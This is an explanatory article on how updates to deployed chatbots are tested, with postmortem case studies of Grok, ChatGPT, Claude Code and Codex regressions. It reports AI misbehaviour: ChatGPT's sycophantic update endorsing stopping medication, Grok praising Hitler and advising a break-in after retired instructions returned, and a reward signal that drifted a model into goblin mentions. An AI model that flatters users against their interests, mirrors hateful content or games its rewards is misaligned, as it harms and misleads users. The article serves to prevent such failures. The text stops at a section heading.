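# Regression tests, simulated releases and usage audits for changes to deployed AI systems

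## What changes when a deployed chatbot is updated, and how is it checked?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies keep changing chatbots after release by rewriting instructions, adjusting settings, fixing bugs and replacing older models with newer ones. Sometimes a change makes previously acceptable behaviour worse, which software engineers call a regression. Chatbot developers have more than once learnt of a regression from their users.

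After one such episode with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, The Irish Times (2025) reported that the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that platforms could avoid these errors through regression testing, simulations and better audits of use. The errors each method can catch depend a good deal on which part of the system has changed.

### One message, from the text box to the reply

Suppose a user types, "Feeling great, so I'm quitting my blood pressure pills today!! Good plan, right?" The harness, the code around the model, always places this message in a longer text, sends that text to the model and processes the response.

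The system prompt comes at the top of that text, before the user's messages, and contains the developer's standing instructions. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and describe a "prompt stack" in which the company that trained the model sets baseline rules, a business that builds a product on the model adds its own, and users may save preferences that rank lowest. The developer's instructions persist across conversations, and the developer can change them by editing the text, without retraining the model. The effect can be large. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives scores for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a test of tool use over several turns. The model scored 22.9 with the default prompt and 36.0 with two added instructions. Including the default prompt twice, to add length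 without new content, gave 23.6. These scores come from single runs, and repeated runs can differ by up to 3%, but the 13-point gain is much larger than that.

The conversation history comes below the system prompt. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the earlier turns each time, and in a long conversation it may shorten or drop some of them. A developer can change how much the harness keeps and when it drops the rest. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug in this step made the company's programming assistant forgetful, though the model had not changed.

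The harness may also retrieve and add pages from a search index or notes it saved from the user's earlier conversations. For the message about the pills, it might fetch a leaflet on blood pressure drugs. The developer can replace the documents, change how they are ranked, or fetch fewer of them.

All of this goes to the model, which the developer can swap for another version without training anything. A business that rents its model from a provider may get a new version without asking for one. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, point out that OpenAI had updated gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023, with no visible sign to the developers who had built on it.

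Then there are the settings. For every possible next token the model computes a raw score z, and a piece of software called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The best-known setting, temperature (T), enters like this:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature (T) concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example with four tokens scoring 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2. Changing one number in a configuration file can therefore greatly change how often the model picks its highest-scoring token. Other settings cap response length or set how much the model reasons before it replies.

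Sometimes the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A developer can add tools, reword their descriptions or change what happens when a call fails. Small differences in wording matter more in tool requests than in conversation. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, a request to look up an order differs by only a few tokens from a request to escalate the case to a human.

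The last component is the output filter, a program (often a smaller model) that blocks or replaces certain responses before the user sees them. If the developer tightens it, the user with the pills may get a refusal instead of the sound advice the chatbot used to give.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test feeds the program a fixed input and compares the result with the one correct output. A single failure normally means a bug. Now suppose a developer finds the chatbot's replies stiff and adds one line, "match the user's tone," to the system prompt.

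To see what the line does, the developer sends the pill message once under the old prompt and once under the new. The old reply is a calm warning, while the new one is breezier and its warning vaguer. The edit may have caused the difference, but so may chance, because the decoder usually draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the top-scoring token, but replies can still vary. Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

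This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, influences the order in which it adds. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts by rewriting the underlying routines, but in a speed test on a smaller model, the tuned version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the practices that still rely on identical inputs giving identical outputs. Hydari and Iqbal consider repeatable runs useful for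 tracing what caused a change, but for predicting live behaviour they recommend doing many runs and measuring the success rate.

Even if the output were repeatable, the developer would still have to decide what counts as correct. "Please ring your doctor first" is a fine reply to the pill message, and so is a cheerful paragraph that ends in a firm warning. A test that compared replies with a stored answer would reject nearly all the good ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore has testers check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, rather than for exact wording. For the pill message, the constraint might be that the reply warns against stopping the pills without medical advice. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, decides whether a reply meets the constraint.

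Individual failures mean less than they do in ordinary software, even on tasks with one right answer. Ma and colleagues had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four different prompts, and treated each pair of models as an update. Across these updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, a change called a negative flip. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still caused at least one negative flip. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the difficulty remains. If every negative flip blocked an update, few updates would ship, yet the overall average can hide a cluster of failures. In the GitHub discussions they tested, 90% of the negative flips fell on toxic threads, which made up 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues propose testing "slices", groups of related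 cases that are judged together against a pass threshold, and *CASPER* (2026) builds an automated method on that idea. For the tone edit, one slice might hold fifty messages in which cheerful people announce risky medical decisions.

But someone has to think of that slice, and the tone edit gives little hint of it. A programmer who changes a currency converter can usually skip retesting the login page, because the code shows which parts depend on which. The new line in the system prompt, however, precedes every message, so it can affect replies on any subject, and the chatbot may answer a furious user with fury. In an account that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI attributed a Grok failure in July 2025 to several prompt lines, including an instruction to understand a post's tone and reflect it.

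There is also some evidence that style instructions affect a model's internal processing more than safety instructions do. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that persona and format instructions changed this processing deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it. The depth of the change correlated with the size of the effect on behaviour (0.76). If that holds for the chatbot in question, a developer who adds "but always stay safe" after the tone line gets less protection than the wording suggests.

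Suppose a second developer adds "keep replies under 40 words" in the same week. Alone, the tone line produces a cheerful opening followed by a paragraph of warning, and the length line produces one sober sentence of warning. With both in place, the reply may be short and cheerful with no room for the warning, even though each edit passed its own test. OpenAI suspects something similar contributed to its excessively flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the changes in that update had looked beneficial individually.

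Prompts and models interact in the same way. When Ma and colleagues moved from the March to the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on one dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with an instruction that included examples. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten pending changes form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible bundles, but the developer can test the exact bundle about to ship. If it fails, ablation can help find the cause. The developer removes one component at a time, such as a line of the prompt, and measures the difference. In the pill example, removing either line could bring the warning back, so neither is the sole cause.

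### The checks, in the order a change meets them

The sequence below is a composite, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each described parts of it. A small edit may go through only a few of the steps.

The first check is code review, in which a colleague reads the proposed edit and considers whether it does what its author intends and whether it should be made. The tone line gives the reviewer little to judge by, because it is only four words long and looks harmless.

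Next, the developer runs a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases, on the old and new versions. It compares the results to check whether anything it already knows to test for has got worse. This is a kind of offline evaluation, meaning a test on prepared inputs without live users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* calls for rerunning the suite whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking changes, or the document collection has a major update.

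In an expert trial, experienced staff talk to the new version at length to see whether anything feels wrong that the test cases don't cover. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".

Deployment simulation uses real conversations instead of invented ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response, and has the candidate version write a new one. The candidate works from the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including the user message it must answer. The aim is to predict how the new version will behave on the messages people send, including how often it will misbehave. Realistic prefixes also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may alter its behaviour.

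After that, the developer tests the change on live users. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users receive different versions, and the developer compares ratings, preferences and usage to see which version people respond to better. A staged rollout then releases the change to a growing share of users, to find out whether problems appear while few people are exposed. It may include a soak period, during which exposure stays limited for a time before the next increase. After release, a usage audit systematically examines real conversations for faults, to find out what the released version is doing and how often. OpenAI can check its forecasts by taking the same measurements on live traffic as in the simulation.

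Rollback restores the version that was in use before the change. How fast a developer can undo the damage depends on which part changed. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to put the earlier ChatGPT model back, and edited the system prompt as a stopgap.

### Unintended, unpopular and unauthorised changes

Suppose the tone line goes live and complaints arrive. The developer may have wanted warmer replies and also got replies that applaud people for quitting their medication. Regression suites, simulations and usage audits exist to catch unintended effects like this, because the developer would recognise the fault on seeing it.

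Users may also dislike the chummy replies even when they are exactly what the developer planned. Regression tests are little help here because their pass marks reflect what the developer wants. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits. The company accepted that tradeoff, but many users did not. Developers have to learn whether a change is unpopular from users, through A/B tests, staged rollouts and feedback channels. However, popularity is a poor guide to whether a change is harmful; the flattering ChatGPT update, for example, did well in its A/B test.

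Another possibility is that an employee added the line without permission. Better test cases would not have helped then, because an edit that bypasses the process is never tested. xAI has offered this explanation twice. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, the company said in a statement carried by VentureBeat that an unauthorised modification had circumvented its code review. The remedies are to restrict who can alter the live system, use software that rejects any edit without a second person's approval, and keep a log that lets the company compare the running prompt with the approved one.

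One edit can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, an employee who adds the tone line without approval may also not expect the advice about the pills. The labels also depend largely on the company's own account of what it intended and who approved the edit, which outsiders can seldom verify.

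## How did faulty updates to Grok, ChatGPT and Claude Code get through?

Most of the evidence about these failures comes from the companies responsible for them. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had an interest in how the failures were portrayed, but only they had the logs, test results and earlier versions. Some of their accounts are much more detailed than others. Anthropic's includes version numbers and the exact wording of a harmful instruction, whereas xAI explained its first faulty edit in a few posts on X.

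### Two Grok edits that skipped review

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that several X users found the instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open for users to read. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, confirmed the change and said that the employee had thought it would help, and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. In a separate post he said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk had no part in the change and that "the system is working as it should".

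That reading is generous. Publishing the prompt did help, because strangers read it and complained, but by then the fault had reached the public. A colleague asked to approve the line could have spotted the problem just by reading it, since this instruction, unlike "match the user's tone," looks bad as written.

Somebody made the second edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, changing the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The new text directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to VentureBeat, the bot then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence, in nearly every thread, even when a user asked why enterprise software is hard to replace. Users and journalists were soon sharing screenshots.

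Testing Grok with a dozen everyday questions would have exposed a fault this common, but the edit had bypassed xAI's review. The company did not say who made the edit or how.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to take public feedback on each change. It also said it would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

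### Grok's sixteen hours in July 2025

Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of Grok, meaning code that runs earlier in the chain. The update put a set of deprecated (retired but not deleted) instructions back into Grok's input, according to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

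Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and advised one user on breaking into another user's home. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), it repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI said it noticed the undesired responses on the morning of 8 July. It disabled the bot 16 hours after the update, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time.

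xAI ran ablations and other experiments on the instructions and identified three lines as the main causes. The first was to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The second was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

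The lines could work together if, for example, a user posts a hateful rant and tags Grok. The instruction about tone pulls the reply towards the rant, the one about being engaging makes a dull refusal less likely, and the one about offence removes a reason to hold back. If the harness then includes that reply in the thread it sends with the next request, the next reply has something worse to match. xAI described a similar effect, in which the lines reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech.

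xAI later said that it runs "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. Perhaps the evaluations did not cover this code change, or perhaps they covered it and missed the fault. One plausible explanation is that xAI tested the wrong text. If a suite pairs the model with the approved prompt, it will pass, because the approved prompt doesn't contain the retired lines. To catch this fault, the test cases would have had to go through the same code as a live post on X, and some of them would have had to be hostile threads.

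How much the model contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts is disputed. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) quotes Musk as calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which could be an effect of either its instructions or its training.

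A bipartisan group of House members suspected that the problem lay in Grok's training. In a letter to Musk, reproduced in full in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), they pointed out that Grok readily produces Nazi ideology once certain filters are removed. They asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the outputs reflect patterns in the training data and in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

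xAI replied in August through its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, she wrote, and other services that used the same model had behaved normally.

Both sides can be right, because a model's output depends on both its weights and its input. The ablations that xAI described varied the input and kept the model the same, and they support the claim that the bot would not have behaved this way without those three lines. The lawmakers were asking why the model responded to the lines so badly. An experiment to answer that would give other models the same instructions and threads and check whether they also praise Hitler. If most don't, part of the fault lies in Grok's training, even though nobody changed it that week.

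The lawmakers' letter is also weak in its discussion of filters, which draws on Grok's own posts attributing the bot's behaviour to "Elon's recent tweaks". A chatbot's statements about its own configuration are poor evidence, because the model generates them like any other text and may have no information about what its developer changed.

xAI had, however, made a deliberate change that same weekend. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that the company updated Grok's public prompt over the 4 July holiday, telling it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That resembles the retired line about not fearing to offend, which xAI went on to blame. The company's ablations may well have shown that the retired lines did most of the damage. But an edit that xAI had intended was pushing in the same direction a few days earlier,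 and this makes "unintended update" a less complete explanation than it sounds.

xAI deleted the retired code, reworked the system around it and published the new prompt. Lim told the House members that the company had also added pre-release tests and shared data about the bot for the public to examine. Jewish Insider's report on the letter does not describe the tests. Representative Tom Suozzi, one of the letter's leaders, thanked xAI for a thorough response and warned that companies racing to build commercially successful products must watch for bigoted outputs.

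A separate group from both chambers had asked more pointed questions in the Senate letter. They wanted to know which tests xAI runs before an update, whether any cover antisemitism, what checks it added after the May incident, and whether there were warning signs before either release. Those answers are needed to tell whether xAI lacked a test or had one and skipped it.

### ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

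OpenAI's failure was different because the update went through the whole process. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already released several updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The faulty update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The feedback change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

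A small calculation shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary signal. Let P be the primary score, U the score based on user ratings, and w the weight on the primary signal:

R = wP + (1 − w)U

In reply to the message about quitting blood pressure pills, a careful warning might get P = 0.9 and U = 0.4, while enthusiastic support gets P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. (All numbers in this example are invented.) With w = 0.8, the warning wins by 0.80 to 0.58. With w = 0.5, the enthusiastic reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The order flips at a weight of about 0.56. If three new signals all favor the enthusiastic reply and each takes 0.15 of the total weight, adding any one or two of them leaves the warning ahead, but adding all three lowers w to 0.55 and puts the enthusiastic reply ahead. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that its changes had combined in a similar way.

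Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour. OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused on direct harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not yet added that work to the process.

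In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to score well on those same ratings. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but not whether the ratings were a good thing to train for.

The expert testers were the only check that came close to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers were uneasy, and it went ahead with the release. It later said this was the wrong decision. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, considers the decision the biggest miss of the episode.

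I'd be wrong to treat such unease as a reliable alarm, though, without knowing how often it occurs.

 OpenAI gave no figure for how many earlier updates had drawn the same reaction and turned out fine.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI didn't announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that people were noticing the inappropriate praise by the weekend. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and had finished by late Tuesday, about five days after the rollout started. In its first and shorter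 explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the concerns were qualitative and an A/B test looked good. It also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to offer some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. Its release notes would cover small updates too and list their known limitations.

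### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is a harness that lets Anthropic's models read files, run commands and edit programs over many steps. In early March 2026, users began complaining that it had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model.

The earliest of the Claude Code changes lowered the default reasoning effort. When Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic switched the default to medium on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Its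 tests had predicted the small loss of quality, but not how much customers would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money for people returning to an old session. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic caches the processed text to make the next request cheaper. After an hour's break, the text is no longer in the cache and the whole session has to be processed again. The engineers therefore wanted to remove old reasoning once, from the first request after the break.

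A bug made Claude Code remove older reasoning on every turn after a break, instead of only on the first. If a programmer went to lunch with 20 blocks of reasoning in the session, the first request after lunch should have dropped the older blocks, and reasoning should then have built up as usual. Instead, each new request kept only the latest block. By turn 30, the model would still have its edits from turns 21 to 28 but no record of why it had made them. If the programmer sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The model repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also caused requests to miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

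This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One involved message queues and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

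Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer to see whether it could have caught the bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, the newer model Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which was already known, and Anthropic didn't report how often the reviewer raised false alarms. Still, the result suggests that reviewers of a change like this one need to see the code it interacts with as well as the code being changed.

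The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The original set evidently contained nothing sensitive to the effect, and a drop of that size is easy to miss unless the sample is large. The timing may also have made the fault harder for users to identify. Anthropic added the line on the same day it released a stronger model, so anyone comparing the product before and after 16 April was measuring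 the gain and the loss together. An ablation avoids this by changing only the line and keeping the model the same. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The changes overlapped, which made their effects confusing. From 26 March to 7 April the lower effort setting and the deletion bug were both live, but the bug affected only people who had left a session idle. None of the three changes was live between 10 and 16 April. The combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first found it hard to tell the resulting complaints from the usual ones. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

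Anthropic's public response made things worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some changes for their benefit, and only after that published the full account. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. The company denies intentionally degrading its models and told Nolan that the faults had specific technical causes, though it acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. All three changes were meant to shorten waits or reduce the number of tokens, so pressure to save computing power may have led to them even if nobody intended the loss of quality.

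It is unclear how large that loss was. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and task completion. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the effect of the word limits on one evaluation, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is weak evidence of a decline, and it doesn't measure the effect of the bug in Claude Code.

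Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt with a broad suite of evaluations for each model, and to continue its ablations. Changes that might trade intelligence for other benefits would get a soak period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, improve its review tools, apply model-specific instructions only to their intended model, and explain product decisions in more detail on X. It reset usage limits for all subscribers.

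### Faults in the servers

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had traced a different set of failures to the computers and software that run Claude, not to its prompts or models.

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because after one request was misrouted, the user's later requests tended to go to the same server.

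From 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of server gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who wrote in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

A workaround for an earlier problem had hidden the last bug. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and it added the workaround. The following August its engineers traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different levels of precision and so sometimes gave different results for the top token. They corrected this and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. Removing it exposed the hidden bug, which was in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. For certain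 batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's usual checks are benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and an early release to a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a final score can look normal even when individual steps have gone wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

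Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on its live systems, and build tools for investigating users' reports without compromising privacy. These measures improved its checks on the servers, but the next failures, in 2026, were in Claude Code's settings, conversation handling and prompt. Anthropic immediately confirmed that its servers were unaffected.

### Comparable cases at OpenAI

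Claude Code's main rival, OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, had a similar problem in autumn 2025. Complaints grew after the release of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. The team found several smaller problems rather than one large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. Quality also fell when Codex summarised a long conversation several times to save space, which happened in more sessions over time. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested two months of prompt changes and ruled them out as a cause.

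As part of the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that outside customers used. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off for particular users. Each flag can make the staff's version differ from the customers'. Tibo promised a permanent team to watch how Codex performs in real use.

OpenAI's investigation may still have missed a bug. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the programmer johnzfitch claims to have found one that first shipped in version 0.43.0 on 1 October 2025, and that he reported in January 2026. This is his own account and deserves some caution. If it is right, the bug was already in the product during the investigation, which included evaluations of every version from 0.40 onwards.

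OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault so mild that it survived several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this did not seem alarming and OpenAI took no action. With GPT-5.4, goblins were mentioned much more often, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate nearly 80 times that of all other responses.

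The cause was again a reward signal. This one was meant to encourage a nerdy style, but it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and it probably grew stronger when OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI dropped the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to limit mentions of goblins. The investigation also produced new tools for auditing model behaviour. A regression suite that compared each version only with the previous one might have passed every step of a drift like this.

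OpenAI has also released models that were worse in ways it had measured or could have expected. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* quotes chief executive Sam Altman admitting that the company "just screwed that up" with the writing of GPT-5.2. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and that it sometimes neglects one thing when it focuses on another.

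In the most recent case, almost the reverse of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make its replies shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in the safety document that OpenAI published the same day, though fewer than the August model. Its replies to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter on average, and its score, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On the harder questions, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On a mental health test it fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of about 0.97 for the new version.

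So the tests worked, and OpenAI released the update anyway. That may be a reasonable trade-off, since overlong, flattering answers have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't easily judge, because the published figures cover what users lost, but the release note included no comparative results for the reduction in flattery.

### Missing tests, ignored signals and bypassed procedures

The table leaves out GPT-5.2, where the problem was one of priorities. It also includes no updates that a test stopped, because companies have little reason to report them. The table therefore cannot show how often the checks succeed.

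| Case | What changed | Time live | How it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One line in the prompt | "Briefly" | Bypassed procedure |
| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt of the bot on X | Not stated | Bypassed procedure |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that restored retired instructions | 16 hours | Probably a missing test of the assembled input |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Training rewards and other changes | About 5 days | Missing test and ignored signal |
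| Claude servers, August–September 2025 | Routing, a server setting and token selection | About 1 to 6 weeks, depending on the bug and platform | Insensitive tests; slow link from complaints to causes |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Several small faults | Varied | Missing or insensitive tests |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | A reward for a nerdy style | Several months | Missing test; early signal judged harmless |
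| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Default reasoning effort | 34 days | Loss measured and accepted |
| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Deletion of earlier reasoning | 15 days | Missing test of idle sessions; internal setup hid the bug |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | Word limits in the prompt | 4 days | Suite too narrow |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | Shorter, less flattering replies | Released 29 October | Loss measured and accepted |

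Most of these failures got through because tests were missing or not sensitive enough, but simply writing more tests would not be enough. The sycophancy and goblin cases needed tests for behaviours that nobody had thought to measure. The deletion bug, and probably Grok's retired instructions, needed tests on the same system that the public was using. For the word limits and the server bugs, Anthropic needed more sensitive measurements. The clearest warning that was ignored was the unease of OpenAI's expert testers. Of the changes listed, only xAI's two prompt edits bypassed procedures.

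## How is a regression suite for a language model built?

Suppose the developer who added "match the user's tone" wants to catch the next such mistake before users do. The developer collects test cases, freezes them, picks a grader for each and records how the current version performs. The developer then runs the new version on the same cases, compares the results by category and decides whether to release it.

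Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting a suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because changes to a young product usually have effects large enough to show in a small sample. Mature products need more tasks, and harder ones.

### Choosing the cases and freezing them

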